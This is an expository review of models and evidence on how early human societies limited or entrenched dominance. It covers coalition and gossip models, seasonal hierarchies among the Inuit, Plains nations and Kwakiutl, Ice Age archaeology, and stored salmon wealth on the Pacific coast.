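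The model also assumes that high-ranking males never combine in defence. In the example, the top two have 39.4% between them and would easily beat the bottom six. Pandit and van Schaik say that nobody has seen such retaliation, but at Arnhem two high-ranking chimpanzees joined forces to hold the top position. Frequent levelling coalitions in groups where one male fathers nearly all the young would count against the model.

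Pandit and van Schaik think the same logic could explain levelling among foragers without invoking weapons or moral communities, because most forager men have one wife and language makes coordination easier. However, levelling may be part of the reason strong men do not take several wives, in which case the model should explain a low *b* rather than assume it.

### Why a bystander would defend a victim

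In Pandit and van Schaik's model, coalition members share what they win. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), Sergey Gavrilets considered a harder case, in which a bystander defends a victim and gets none of the disputed resource. He found that this can still benefit the bystander, because the bystander and the bully compete to leave offspring in the next generation.

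The argument uses a contest success function, a formula that turns each competitor's resources or effort into a share of a prize. Gavrilets used a version named after the economist Gordon Tullock:

*wᵢ* = *Rᵢ*ᵝ / (*R₁*ᵝ + *R₂*ᵝ + … + *R*ₙᵝ)

*Rᵢ* is the amount of resource that individual *i* has collected, *wᵢ* is his share of the group's offspring, and *n* is the size of the group. The exponent β measures how decisive an advantage is. If one of two rivals has collected twice as much of the resource as the other, he gets 67% of the offspring when β is 1, 80% when it is 2 and 94% when it is 4.

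In the simulations, groups of ten individuals with different fighting abilities find units of a resource. When one individual (the owner) finds a unit, another (the bully) may try to take it. Each can fight or back down. Fighting harms both, but it harms the loser more. Inherited thresholds determine how much stronger than its opponent an individual must be before it fights, with one threshold for when it is the owner and another for when it is the bully. These thresholds evolve by natural selection.

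If nobody helps and fights are damaging, weaker owners give up what they own without a fight. The result resembles an ape society, with few fights, little respect for ownership and very unequal numbers of offspring.

Gavrilets then added a third individual, with his own inherited threshold, who sees the conflict and may fight on the owner's side. He never receives any of the resource, so his best direct outcome is to lose nothing. But suppose four males have 6, 4, 4 and 4 units and β is 2. The richest tries to take one unit from another male while a third watches.

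| | Bully | Owner | Bystander | Fourth male | Bystander's share of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft prevented | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16/84 = 19.0% |
| Theft succeeds | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16/90 = 17.8% |

The theft lowers the bystander's share although he still has his 4 units. Squaring makes the bully's seventh unit count for more than the owner's fourth, so the total in the denominator rises. In general, a transfer of δ units hurts everyone else in the group if

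(*R*_bully + δ)ᵝ − *R*_bullyᵝ > *R*_ownerᵝ − (*R*_owner − δ)ᵝ

This is true for any β above 1 when the bully already has at least as much as the owner. Gavrilets calls the resulting pressure to stop such transfers the egalitarian drive. If β were 1, the theft would not affect the bystander, and if it were below 1, he would gain from it.

The drive is weak, however. In the example, the bystander does better to prevent the theft only if he gives up less than about 0.17 units to do so. If the group had six more males with 4 units each, the limit would be only about 0.07, because one theft changes a smaller part of the total. The drive is stronger when the bully is already rich, because with β at 2, the theft of one unit increases the denominator by two plus twice the gap between the bully's and the owner's resources before the theft.

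In the simulations, the losses from fighting were large compared with this benefit. The loser of a dispute over 1 unit lost 2, 4 or 8 units, and the winner lost 10% to 40% as much. A helper that would lose 4 units in defeat and 0.4 in victory would expect to lose 2.2 units at even odds and 0.58 with a 95% chance of winning. Both figures are far above the limit in the four-male example, which suggests that helping is worthwhile mainly when it makes the bully back down.

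Helping therefore evolves only if two partners are much stronger together than apart. Gavrilets set a coalition's strength at

*S* = *s̄* × *n*ᵅ

where *s̄* is the partners' average strength, *n* is their number (here always 2) and α measures how well they combine. A value of 2 corresponds to Lanchester's square law. Two partners have twice their average strength when α is 1, four times when it is 2 and eight times when it is 3. Gavrilets ran 729 combinations of settings and concluded that helping needs an α of at least 3, so the square law is not enough for a single helper. More helpers might make up the difference, since three partners under the square law would have nine times their average strength, but the model allows only one.

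Without differences in strength, nobody could take much from anybody else, so a helper would have little to prevent. But if the bully is stronger than any two others combined, helping fails. Individuals evolve to help when they judge that they and the owner can win together. Accurate judgements of strength make helping more likely, as do small groups and high values of β.

Where helping victims of bullying evolves, bullying falls dramatically but does not disappear, and owners become much more willing to defend what they have. The helpers need not be related to the victims, expect favours in return or care about their own reputations.

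The model's results depend almost entirely on β, the exponent relating resources to number of offspring, which Gavrilets assumed and did not derive. All the simulations used values of 2, 3 or 4, so someone with twice the resources has at least four times the offspring. That is plausible for males competing for mates, but less so for food, since a well-fed family gains little from more of it. If reproductive success rose less than proportionally with resources among early humans, the model would give them no reason to help a bully's victim.

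The bystander's choices are also very limited, because he can't side with the bully or overthrow him and take his place. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) used a contest success function to model three people who share power in an authoritarian state. In their model, two may combine to remove the third even though both foresee that they will then turn on each other. A coalition against the strongest can therefore be a step towards one person's rule.

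Gavrilets suggests that the egalitarian drive allowed empathy and a dislike of inequality to evolve. This is an extrapolation, since the simulations contain only fighting thresholds. If he is right, a sincere preference for fairness could have evolved because two people could reliably defeat one.

### Alliances learned from shared fights

An earlier model by Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, involves no calculation of costs and benefits. The agents simply like or dislike one another according to past fights. Two of them come into conflict at random, and each of the others notices with a probability called awareness, set at 0.5 by default. Anyone who notices may help one side, with probability

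*h* = 1 / [1 + ((1 − *h₀*)/*h₀*) × exp(−η*x*)]

where *x* is his affinity towards the person he might help, *h₀* is the chance that he helps someone he feels neutral about (5% by default) and η is how strongly affinity affects his decision (0.5 by default). Affinity rises by 1 between agents who win together and by 0.5 between those who lose together. It falls by 0.5 between opponents, and all affinities fade over time. One shared victory raises the chance of help from 5% to 8%, and an affinity of 10 raises it to 89%.

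Coalition strength follows the square law, meaning that it equals the members' average strength times the square of their number. A side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two sides' combined strength. A lone fighter of strength 10 therefore loses 78% of his fights against three opponents whose average strength is 4.

Early victories make later help more likely, which leads to more victories. A group without alliances can therefore suddenly form a strong one, whose members always support one another, after a small increase in group size, awareness or willingness to help, or when affinities fade slightly more slowly. Within an alliance, success depends little on individual strength. But success can differ greatly between alliances, so alliances alone do not make the group equal.

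In a model by Gavrilets and colleagues, equality requires the young to inherit the friends and enemies of their parents or role models. Members of a large alliance win more fights and have more offspring, who join the same alliance, until it includes everyone. In one run, a group of 20 agents became stably egalitarian when inheritance was complete and affinities faded at half the default rate. In the model, the shift to equality can take only several generations.

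The result is fragile. In another run with complete inheritance but the default rate of fading, the alliance was fairly stable while at least one outsider remained, but it quickly broke up after growing to include everyone, because its members had only each other left to fight. Gavrilets and colleagues also found that lasting equality is impossible if the average of the four changes in affinity is negative. This average is 0.125 at the default values, but it becomes −0.125 if a shared defeat lowers affinity by 0.5 instead of raising it, as might happen if people who lose together blame each other.

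Gavrilets and colleagues assumed that winners share the spoils equally, so part of the equality they find comes from that assumption. They argue that better memory and greater awareness took early humans across the threshold, though they say it is an open empirical question whether apes and humans lie on opposite sides of it. Bissonnette and colleagues' comparison found no link between male coalitions and brain size, which is some evidence against this account. Gavrilets and colleagues also suggest that females should reach equality more easily because mothers and daughters are often close. But rhesus macaque females have both strong family alliances and steep ranks, which suggests that inherited alliances can also preserve inequality between families.

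### Gossip as the tipping factor

Guillaume Calmettes and James Weiss made language the cause of the change. In *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, 15 agents want to dominate and resent being dominated. Each has a dominance score that combines these two traits and depends on age, rising from zero at birth to a peak at 25 and returning to zero at 50. A coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by a gossip factor

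γ(*N*) = γₘₐₓ / [1 + (*N*/*K*)ʰ]

where γₘₐₓ measures language skill, *N* is the size of the coalition, *K* is the size at which gossip loses half its power and the exponent *h* sets how quickly it does so. Calmettes and Weiss set *K* at 150, a common estimate of how many people can keep up ties through gossip, and *h* at 2. Each simulated year, agents move between coalitions until nobody can improve their rank by moving again.

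The whole group outranks its strongest member if

γₘₐₓ > [1 + (*N*/*K*)ʰ] × (highest score / sum of all scores)

With 15 agents, the term in square brackets is 1.01, so γₘₐₓ has to exceed roughly the strongest agent's share of the total score. In a typical run, equality appeared intermittently once γₘₐₓ reached about 0.15 and became permanent above about 0.35. Between those values, the group returned to a single ruler whenever an unusually dominant agent reached his prime.

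The change is abrupt because gossip works almost as well among 15 people as among two, so every extra member strengthens a coalition. When *K* is smaller than the group, the group splits into several coalitions instead. In a simulation with *K* at 150 and gossip losing power steeply beyond that size, 1,500 people formed about ten coalitions of roughly 150 each.

The condition for equality is too easy to meet, because the coalition of everyone includes the ruler, so his own score counts towards the total that outranks him. If the others had to beat him without his help, the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.35 would rise to about 0.18 and 0.54. Calmettes and Weiss say that a ruler without allies must join the coalition or fall to the bottom, but that is true only if the others can defeat him on their own.

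The transition happened with three distributions of dominance traits. To allow for free-riders, Calmettes and Weiss gave each coalition a random effectiveness between 0 and 1, which raised the threshold only from 0.15 to 0.18. But the agents never choose whether to shirk, so this does not show that a coalition would survive if each member could leave the risks to others. Calmettes and Weiss acknowledge that they cannot test whether the final arrangement would withstand rival strategies. They also infer equality inside the coalition from its members' resentment of being dominated, without modelling how members divide power or food.

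They propose that equality came before weapons, because a hierarchical, chimpanzee-like group died out within about 90 years when they made its attacks 200 times as deadly. But they kept the number of attacks the same, and deaths far outnumbered births. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals fight less often when injuries do more harm, which could have let a hierarchical group survive with weapons.

A small, talkative group under a lasting ruler would seem to be evidence against the model, and the violent shaman in Greenland is a possible case. The model's supporters could reply that his dominance score was unusually high. Such cases are weak evidence for or against the model until someone measures dominance scores and gossip independently.

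### Avoiding bullies instead of fighting them

Levelling by coalition requires people to agree on a target and act together. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, asked whether people could manage without this if they could choose whom to meet. In each round, every agent visits one other agent, and both decide whether to fight over a resource or give way. The payoffs to the higher-ranked agent are:

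| | Opponent fights | Opponent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked agent fights | *f* | 1 |
| Higher-ranked agent gives way | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The lower-ranked agent gets 0 if both fight and otherwise faces the same payoffs. Agents gradually learn from experience whom to visit and how to behave as visitors and as hosts. They can avoid fights by settling on a convention, such as visitors taking the resource and hosts giving way. Since everyone makes one visit per round, everyone gets a turn.

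High-ranking agents start to break the convention when *f* reaches 0.4. Below that, an agent does better by giving way if its opponent is going to fight. Above it, the strongest agent does better by fighting, whatever its opponent does.

If agents meet at random, the convention breaks down completely when *f* is near 0.7, and the top half of the group always fights while the bottom half always gives way. If they can choose whom to visit, they learn to avoid hosts who beat them, and most of the group keeps the convention at every value of *f* up to 1. Bullies never make up more than about a fifth of the group. Agents lower in the hierarchy receive more visits and gain more in total.

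In another version, rank depends on accumulated payoffs. An agent that rises in rank starts to fight visitors and loses them, so it earns less, falls in rank and becomes accommodating again. Over a long enough time, everyone spends about equally long at each rank, and lasting inequality disappears.

The convention survived changes in group size and even very slow learning about partners, but slow learning lengthened the cycles, sometimes beyond the million simulated rounds, so an individual could spend a lifetime under one despot before equality returned. Foley and colleagues suggest that this may be why the rich keep getting richer in real societies where people can in principle change partners.

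Hosts in the model cannot refuse a bully's visit, but he always leaves them with 0.4, so they are never worse off than if nobody had come. A real bully may injure people or take their stores. Foley and colleagues also assumed that bullies cannot stop others from changing partners. The Nambikwara chiefs who lost families to other bands support the model, but bullies who kept their position for years among people free to avoid them would be evidence against it.

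### Comparing the conditions for equality

| Model | Equality becomes possible when | Effect of a larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Pandit and van Schaik | lower-ranking males' payoffs add up to more than the top male's, which requires *b* below a half | does not change how many males a coalition needs |
| Gavrilets | β is above 1 and two partners combine very effectively (α of 3 or more) | weakens the reason to help |
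| Gavrilets and colleagues | fights are frequent, memories last and the young inherit alliances | makes alliances more likely |
| Calmettes and Weiss | the gossip factor exceeds roughly the strongest agent's share of the total score | splits the group once it is too large for gossip |
| Foley and colleagues | agents can choose whom to visit | has little effect |

The models give different results for group size because size has several effects. In Gavrilets's 2012 model, a larger group dilutes the harm that one theft does to a bystander. In the 2008 model, more members mean more conflicts and therefore more shared victories. Both effects could occur in a real band. In *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, another model based on the Hawk-Dove game, small groups also favour equality.

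Awareness of other people's conflicts matters in models where equality depends on helping. Every conflict has a witness in the 2012 model, while awareness is a variable in the 2008 model. Gossip serves a similar purpose in Calmettes and Weiss's model. Agents in Foley and colleagues' model need to know only how others have treated them.

Easy coordination is just as important for coalitions, as Pandit and van Schaik's cost of 0.004 per pair shows. Language, inherited alliances or an agreed convention can reduce this cost. Greater social intelligence may help with all three, but it is not sufficient for equality in any of the models.

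Large differences in strength can also prevent equality in models where people have to defeat a bully. Someone far stronger than the rest can exceed the combined strength of the two partners in Gavrilets's model, or hold too large a share of the total score for the gossip factor in Calmettes and Weiss's model to overcome. Gavrilets and colleagues think that unequal control of weapons, food and information had a similar effect when states emerged, because greater numbers then mattered less. In Foley and colleagues' simulations, avoidance can work against even the strongest bully, but isolation lowers his rank only in the version where his power comes from dealings with the people who avoid him.

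## Hierarchies that came and went with the seasons

The models describe shifts between hierarchy and equality that take years or generations. Some real societies shifted twice a year, once when people who had spent months scattered in small groups gathered in a large camp, and again when the camp broke up. Anthropologists recorded several cases in the first half of the twentieth century. The archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber later used them to argue that people of the last Ice Age also changed their political arrangements with the seasons.

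### Inuit fathers in summer and winter

The French sociologist Marcel Mauss never visited the Arctic, but in 1904–5 he and Henri Beuchat published an essay comparing the reports of people who had. *The Effects of Eskimo Seasonal Variations* (Mauss, 2004), the English version of one chapter, describes two sets of rules among the peoples Mauss called Eskimo, who lived along the coasts from Greenland to Alaska.

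In summer each family lived in its own tent. The father decided where the family went and who got which meat, and in Greenland he had an "absolute right of command" even over his grown sons. He could punish his wife, but was wary of it because she could leave him. In winter, related families moved into a long-house together. Its head was usually an old man who was rich, a good hunter or a shaman. He received visitors, assigned places, shared out meat and helped settle quarrels, but he had little power over the other adults.

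Property rules changed too. In summer a hunter took his whole catch to his own tent, but in winter the housemates divided it equally. A Greenland household that had much more than its neighbours had to give the surplus away. Some Alaskan villages had rich men with vague authority, who could stay rich only if they regularly gave goods away. One ethnographer reported that people had killed chiefs for being too rich.

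A father's command over his sons ended when the family joined the long-house for the winter. Mauss attributed this to the intense shared life of the winter settlement, with its constant festivals. It may also have ended because a son who quarrelled with his father in winter could rely on the other relatives he lived with, who shared their food. No man ruled other men's families in either season, so a father's authority was much narrower than a chief's.

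### Police who served for one hunt

On the North American Plains, power was greatest when people came together. The Cheyenne and Lakota spent much of the year in small bands and gathered in late summer to hunt buffalo and hold the Sun Dance, a religious ceremony. Wengrow and Graeber's *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* (2015) revives a 1948 lecture by the anthropologist Robert Lowie on how these gatherings kept order.

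A hunter who went ahead of the others could scare off the herd, so the camp gave police powers to a warrior society or a clan. The police seized the meat of anyone who hunted without permission, whipped him, destroyed his property, and killed him if he resisted. They also directed the camp's movements and could stop young men from leaving to start a war. In a murder case outside the hunting season, the same men could only try to persuade people.

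The police societies' power ended when the bands went their separate ways, because nobody was left to police. According to Access Genealogy, a society called up for police service automatically stopped acting once the occasion was over. Many of these nations also rotated the job among several societies. If five societies took turns, each would spend four years out of five under the others' authority, so its members had good reason not to set a harsh precedent. Lowie thought people designed these limits because they understood the danger of coercive power.

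Some Plains police were permanent. Among the Iowa, each of the seven chiefs chose two warriors to live in his lodge as bodyguards and serve as police. Seasonal police could also become permanent when a government paid them. According to Plains Humanities, a University of Nebraska reference site, the *akicita*, the traditional Lakota police, filled the ranks of the first agency police force at Pine Ridge when it formed in 1879.

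### Leaders in the dry season and nobles in winter

Nambikwara chiefs led small bands in the dry season, when families could desert them. When the rains came, the bands settled in hilltop villages of several hundred people and planted gardens. A chief who had found food for his band in the dry months could attract many families to his village, where he directed the building of houses and settled disputes. Wengrow and Graeber describe the chiefs' dry-season leadership as "top-down" and their village role as mostly diplomatic.

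The Nambikwara are the weakest of the classic cases. Their chiefs could not coerce anyone, so the seasons changed what a chief did more than his power over others. Paul Aspelin, who worked among them in the 1970s, also found that people's activities in the two seasons overlapped a good deal. Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had described the chiefs, replied that missionaries who had lived there for ten years confirmed his account, and that new roads and airfields might since have changed how people moved.

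The Kwakiutl of Canada's Pacific coast had a much stronger hierarchy. Science News' *‘The Dawn of Everything’ rewrites 40,000 years of human history* describes how nobles ruled over commoners and slaves in their winter villages, while in summer people fished along the coast in clans that were still ranked, but less formally. Many Kwakiutl used different names in the two seasons. Performers called bear dancers and fool dancers had police powers, but only during the winter ceremonies.

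Gathering in large numbers has no fixed effect on rank. It strengthened authority on the Plains and among the Kwakiutl and weakened it among the Inuit. Some groups in central Brazil resembled the Inuit, since their elders had more command on the trail than in the village. These temporary forms of power all depended on a particular place or task, and ended when people left the place or finished the task.

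### From the Plains to the Ice Age

Wengrow and Graeber wanted to explain a conflict between two accounts of early humans. Christopher Boehm assumed that humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago, but many archaeologists had interpreted rich graves and large buildings from the Ice Age as signs of ranked societies.

Wengrow and Graeber propose instead that people in Ice Age Europe set up and dismantled hierarchies with the seasons. Seasons there were much sharper than in most of the places where humans lived, and herds of reindeer, bison and horse moved along regular routes. Large sites often lie where hunters could intercept the herds, such as river fords in the Dordogne in France. Wengrow and Graeber infer that people gathered at these sites for part of the year and dispersed for the rest, as the Inuit and the Plains nations did. They note that the elaborate graves and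 buildings also tend to occur at such places. On their account, people knew from experience that neither hierarchy nor its absence was permanent.

Their 2021 book, *The Dawn of Everything*, extends this argument to farming and cities. They say that early people generally had three freedoms: to move away and find a welcome elsewhere, to disobey orders, and to switch between social arrangements. They ask how most people lost these freedoms.

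### Graves, mammoth-bone houses and stone circles

The richest graves are at Sunghir in Russia, where two children lay head to head beside long lances made of straightened mammoth tusk. Their clothes and those of a man buried nearby bore fox teeth and many thousands of ivory beads. Wengrow and Graeber date the graves to between 30,000 and 26,000 years ago, but later dating puts them at about 34,000 years ago. DNA published in 2017 showed that the children, whom archaeologists had long described as a boy and a girl, were both boys and were not brothers.

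The main argument for inherited rank at Sunghir is that children could hardly have earned the wealth buried with them. The beads took an estimated 10,000 hours to make. At eight hours a day, that is more than three years' work for one person, but twenty people could have done it in about two months, so the beads alone do not require a ruler who could command labour.

Wengrow and Graeber offer a different explanation, that the people in these graves may have been unusual individuals whom others found both impressive and dangerous. One of the Sunghir children had deformed bones, as did one of three young people buried together at Dolní Věstonice in the Czech Republic, and other rich graves in Italy held a dwarf and an unusually tall man. Most of the dead in this period were not buried whole, and people sometimes used stones or mammoth shoulder blades to weigh down the bodies they did bury.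 This explanation is plausible, though many of the skeletons look normal, and it would explain the graves without any hierarchy, seasonal or otherwise.

From about 18,000 to 12,000 years ago, people living between Kraków and Kyiv built circular houses out of mammoth bones and tusks, sometimes arranging the bones in decorative patterns. The archaeologist Olga Soffer found that settlements with such houses, including Mezhyrich in Ukraine, lay along the main rivers and had storage pits, ornaments, amber and seashells, which sites on higher ground generally lacked. She interpreted the river settlements as cold-weather camps and the higher sites as warm-weather camps of the same people.

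This is the best evidence for a seasonal pattern of settlement, but it is weaker evidence about rank. Ornaments may be more common at the river sites simply because people spent more time indoors there. In 2025, archaeologists redated the largest structure at Mezhyrich to about 18,000 years ago and estimated that people used it for at most about 430 years. These estimates cannot show whether people came every winter or who was in charge.

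Göbekli Tepe in south-eastern Turkey dates from around 9000 BC, after the Ice Age. Hunter-gatherers there built stone enclosures with pillars, some more than five metres high, carved with snakes, birds and predators. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson took this as evidence of a complex hierarchy before farming. Wengrow and Graeber connected the site with the yearly arrival of gazelle herds. They thought people had deliberately filled in the enclosures with the remains of feasts, and that the hierarchies there were set up and soon dismantled.

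More recent excavation has weakened this interpretation. Archaeologists have found houses and systems for collecting rainwater at the site, which makes it more likely that some people lived there for much of the year. They also now attribute much of the fill to rubble that slid down the surrounding slopes. Even if each enclosure was used only briefly, that would not show that the hierarchy was temporary, since permanent rulers also rebuild.

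### How to recognise a seasonal hierarchy

Archaeologists can often tell in which season people used a site. Growth lines in the teeth and antlers of animals show the season in which hunters killed them, and chemical traces in bone show where the animals had moved. This evidence can show that people gathered in winter, but not whether the gathering had a ruler or whether he kept his authority after people left.

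| Evidence | Permanent hierarchy | Seasonal hierarchy | No lasting or seasonal hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of rank at camps | at both large and small camps | only at one kind of camp, used by the same people | at neither, or linked only to age and skill |
| Diet and workload recorded in bones | lasting differences between the richly and plainly buried | smaller differences, because privileges last for months | no link with grave goods |
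| Control of stored food | the same households all year | one group during the gathering | shared or held by each household |

These predictions overlap, because a noble family that ruled every winter could leave much the same graves as one that ruled all year. Small camps also leave few remains, so finding no signs of rank there would be weak evidence that rank was absent. The clearest support for a seasonal hierarchy would come from tracing the same people between both kinds of camp and finding ranks in only one. None of the three sites has produced such evidence.

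Large building projects also leave open whether anyone had to obey orders. About 3,260 years ago, hunter-gatherers at Poverty Point in Louisiana built an earthen mound in less than three months, with an estimated 2,000 workers and 1,000 people supporting them. This suggests that a seasonal gathering can build a monument, but not whether it needed rulers to do so. Even the Ju/'hoansi, the standard example of a people without rulers, once held six-week initiations that may have brought more than 200 people together.

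In *Anarchaeology*, a 2022 review of *The Dawn of Everything*, Lawrence Rosen objects that the book fills gaps in the evidence with a story its authors like. He points out that grave goods may represent the dead person's ties to others, not rank, and that the remains of a room can't show who had influence in it. He adds that the book warns against assuming that people in the distant past lived like recent foragers, then makes that assumption itself. This last objection has force for the Plains case, since the hunters Lowie described used horses that Europeans had brought to the Americas. But the ethnography still shows that people can switch between political forms, which refutes the claim that a society must have one form all year.

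It is harder to establish whether Ice Age people switched arrangements knowingly. Lowie's case is persuasive because the Plains nations rotated their police, but such rules leave no archaeological trace. Knowing that another arrangement is possible doesn't give people the power to bring it about. Kwakiutl slaves, for example, remained slaves even though they saw the nobles' courts disband every summer.

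### The case for settled and unequal Ice Age societies

Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, reject the idea that all societies were small, mobile and egalitarian bands for a different reason. They argue that societies varied from place to place between about 129,000 and 11,500 years ago, and that some were large, settled and unequal all year. Their diverse histories model allows for seasonal changes as one kind of variation.

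Like the critics of Knauft's curve, Singh and Glowacki doubt that recent foragers are a good guide to the distant past, and they add that contact with farmers and states changed how foragers lived. In 1928 one observer wrote that Ju/'hoansi leaders had considerable influence, and he and a later anthropologist both reported that leadership was hereditary. But by the 1950s leaders in one area had no power to coerce. Singh and Glowacki suggest that the arrival of Bantu-speaking herders and their headmen in the 1920s had undermined the older leaders. If so, some of the equality that anthropologists admired resulted from domination by outsiders.

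They then list 34 regions where hunter-gatherers moved little, usually because food was dense and reliable. Recent unequal fishing societies are the best-known examples. For earlier times, they list 27 African sites from about 130,000 to 40,000 years ago where people used such food, especially shellfish and fish. Four of these have thick shell heaps, which suggest that people relied on the coast. Many other sites may now be under water, because the sea was 120 metres lower at the height of the last Ice Age.

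A few rich places could have held a large share of all people. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 patches of land of equal size. If 499 of them hold 16 people per 100 square kilometres, about the highest Ju/'hoansi density, and one holds 2,500, as among the densest New Guinean foragers, that one patch has 24% of the people. If the other patches hold only 10, the lower Ju/'hoansi density, its share rises to 33%. Dense societies could therefore have mattered for human evolution even if they were rare, but these densities come from recent peoples, and nobody knows how many such patches existed.

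It is also uncertain whether rich food led to inequality. In Singh and Glowacki's table, only 17 of the 34 regions are marked for substantial inequality, and only one of the eight African entries is, the South African coast between 4,500 and 2,000 years ago. A missing mark may mean only that no evidence survives, but the table gives no direct evidence of unequal societies in Africa during the Ice Age. Singh and Glowacki acknowledge that the rich burials come mostly from Europe and the Mediterranean, date from the last 35,000 years, and remain in dispute. They propose comparing grave goods, bone chemistry and settlement size between rich and poor environments, ideally at Ice Age sites.

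Their table lists the mammoth-bone houses as evidence of settled and unequal life, while Wengrow and Graeber use the same houses as evidence of seasonal change. They disagree partly about how long people stayed there each year, which better seasonal data could help resolve. For now, the archaeological evidence for variety is stronger than the evidence for either kind of hierarchy.

### If egalitarian bands were not the universal starting point

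If Ice Age societies were this varied, the low middle of Knauft's U-shaped curve is at best an average, and the ways the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi restrain leaders were one solution among several.

Theories of human nature that depend on a long egalitarian past would also need to change. Singh and Glowacki argue that people still seek dominance because it was advantageous in some ancestral societies. Boehm can explain the same behavior as a tendency inherited from earlier apes, and one that might still benefit a successful bully. The persistence of dominance-seeking therefore isn't evidence for one account over the other. Richard Wrangham's theory that executions made humans less aggressive faces a more direct problem, because executions could have had less effect wherever followers protected violent male rulers.

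Social intelligence alone cannot have produced equality if people's treatment of one another changed with the season. The Inuit and Kwakiutl were as clever in summer as in winter, and Ice Age people had the same basic intelligence in rich and poor places. People's ability to act against a leader, or to live without him, must also have mattered. Intelligence may still have helped them see the danger of lasting power and devise limits such as rotation. Those limits worked best where followers regularly dispersed and could live without the leader.

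## Storable wealth, settled life and lasting inequality

Seasonal hierarchies ended when people dispersed and could feed themselves without the leader. Many people on the Pacific coast between northern California and southern Alaska could not do this, because they lived through the winter on dried salmon caught at a few river sites that particular kin groups owned. Anyone who resented a noble could leave, but would have to give up the salmon.

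These people did not farm, yet many of their societies had hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves. The French anthropologist Alain Testart concluded in 1982 that the important divide was between people who store a large seasonal harvest and people who don't. Salmon fishers and grain farmers both gather most of their food within a few weeks and eat it for months, and both tend to live in settled, crowded and unequal communities. Stored food is one of the assets that Woodburn grouped under delayed return.

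### From a salmon run to inherited rank

Food can support lasting rank only if some people can keep others away from it. Salmon return to the same rivers at about the same time each year and crowd through narrow stretches, where a few people with a weir can catch thousands. Whoever holds such a stretch controls the catch, but nobody can fence off wandering deer. Mattison, Smith and colleagues argue in *The Evolution of Inequality* that lasting inequality depends on wealth that people can practically defend and pass on.

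Storage gives owners a reason to refuse requests for food. Demand sharing works among mobile foragers partly because a hunter can't eat a whole large animal before it rots. But a family that gives away a basket of dried salmon in November loses food it could have eaten in March.

Stores also tie people to one place. A family can't carry hundreds of kilograms of fish to another camp, so moving away from a bully now means losing a winter's food, a solid house and a share in a weir. Owners also have reason to respect their neighbours' property, so that the neighbours respect theirs.

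A fishing place, unlike a hunter's skill, remains after its owner dies. Once children inherit such places, some people start life owning one and others do not. Owners can let others fish, or feed them in winter, in return for work and loyalty. Salmon spoils unless people clean and dry it quickly, so an owner gains from each extra worker, including slaves.

The steps need not happen in this order. *Assessing population dynamics in the Central Salish Sea, Pacific Northwest Coast* describes changes around the inland sea between Vancouver Island and the mainland, from about 3,200 to 1,000 years ago. Small houses gave way to villages of large plank houses, people began to store food and own resources, and inherited rank replaced earned rank. These changes overlapped for so long that it is hard to say which caused which. Animal bones show that people kept eating much the same species throughout,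 which is evidence against some researchers' earlier view that a growing population had used up the best food and so produced hereditary rank.

### Comparing foragers along the Pacific coast

In *Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies*, Smith and Codding (2021) compared 89 hunter-gatherer societies along this coast to find out which conditions go with inequality. They combined internal ranking, unequal access to food and slavery into one measure, and allowed for similarities between neighbouring and related societies. Societies that relied more on concentrated fish, mainly salmon, and in which people owned the fishing places, were more unequal than those that relied on wild plants. Population pressure, conflict between groups and the difficulty of running larger communities had little or no relation to inequality.

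This result suggests that control over particular places is the important step towards lasting inequality. Storage alone does not seem to be enough. Many Californian foragers stored large quantities of acorns, but in *Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, Smith and Codding describe the plant-gathering communities of much of California as relatively egalitarian. Oaks grow over wide areas, so a family without a good grove could usually find one elsewhere.

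The measure of inequality partly overlaps with its supposed cause. Where a few families own the best fishing places, access to food is almost by definition unequal, which may explain some of the link. Slavery and internal ranking do not have this problem, since families could own fishing places in a society that had neither.

In *Many Seasons Ago*, David Wengrow and David Graeber doubt that the way foragers get food explains their politics. They argue that people in California rejected slavery partly in deliberate contrast to their northern neighbours. Smith and Codding's correlations can't rule this out, since people choose what to eat as well as how to treat captives. But the two explanations are compatible. A community that disapproves of slavery will find it easier to stay free of nobles if no family can cut off the others' food, and the average pattern across 89 societies is unlikely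 to have come from each society making its own separate political choice.

### Why newcomers end up working for others

Owning a good fishing place brings little power if people without one can find another just as good. *The economics of early inequality* (Dow and Reed, 2023) uses an economic model to explain how these alternatives disappear, both for settled foragers and for early farmers.

In the model, a region contains sites of different quality, and people can move freely between them. Each extra person at a site adds some food, but less than the person before, because the amount of land stays the same. Anyone can join a site until its population reaches a threshold, *d*. The site is then closed, because the residents, or insiders, are numerous enough to notice newcomers and drive them away.

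People move between the open sites until food per person is the same at all of them. Anyone without a place at a closed site can get this amount, *w*, at an open one. Insiders will take on an outsider as a worker if the extra food he produces is more than *w*, and they need not give him more than *w* because he can't get more elsewhere. When insiders take on workers, Dow and Reed call the insiders an elite and the workers commoners.

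Suppose a region has three sites, of quality 3, 2 and 1, and a site closes when it has 25 people. The food produced at a site is

output = productivity × quality × √(number of people)

so four times as many people produce only twice as much. When a better climate or better tools raise productivity, people raise more children, and the population grows until average food per person is back where it started, here at 10 units.

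| Productivity | People in the region | Best site | Middle site | Poorest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 9 people, 10 each | 4 people, 10 each | 1 person, 10 |
| 18 | 45 | 25 insiders, 10.8 each | 16 people, 9 each | 4 people, 9 each |
| 24 | 77 | 25 elite, 14.6 each; 11 commoners, 6 each | 25 insiders, 9.6 each | 16 people, 6 each |

With 14 people, every site is open, so the better sites have more people and everyone eats equally well. With 45, the best site is closed and its insiders eat better than everyone else, though people within each site are still equal. With 77, the middle site has closed too, and everyone else has to live on the poorest land or work for someone. One more worker at the best site would add 7.2 units and accept 6 as pay, so the insiders hire 11 people, stopping when another worker would add no more than they would be paid.

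Productivity has more than doubled, but people without a site are 40% worse off. The average is unchanged because the elite has gained what these people lost. The best land has also become underused. The region would produce more food if some people moved from the poorest site to the better ones, but the insiders will admit them only as cheap labour.

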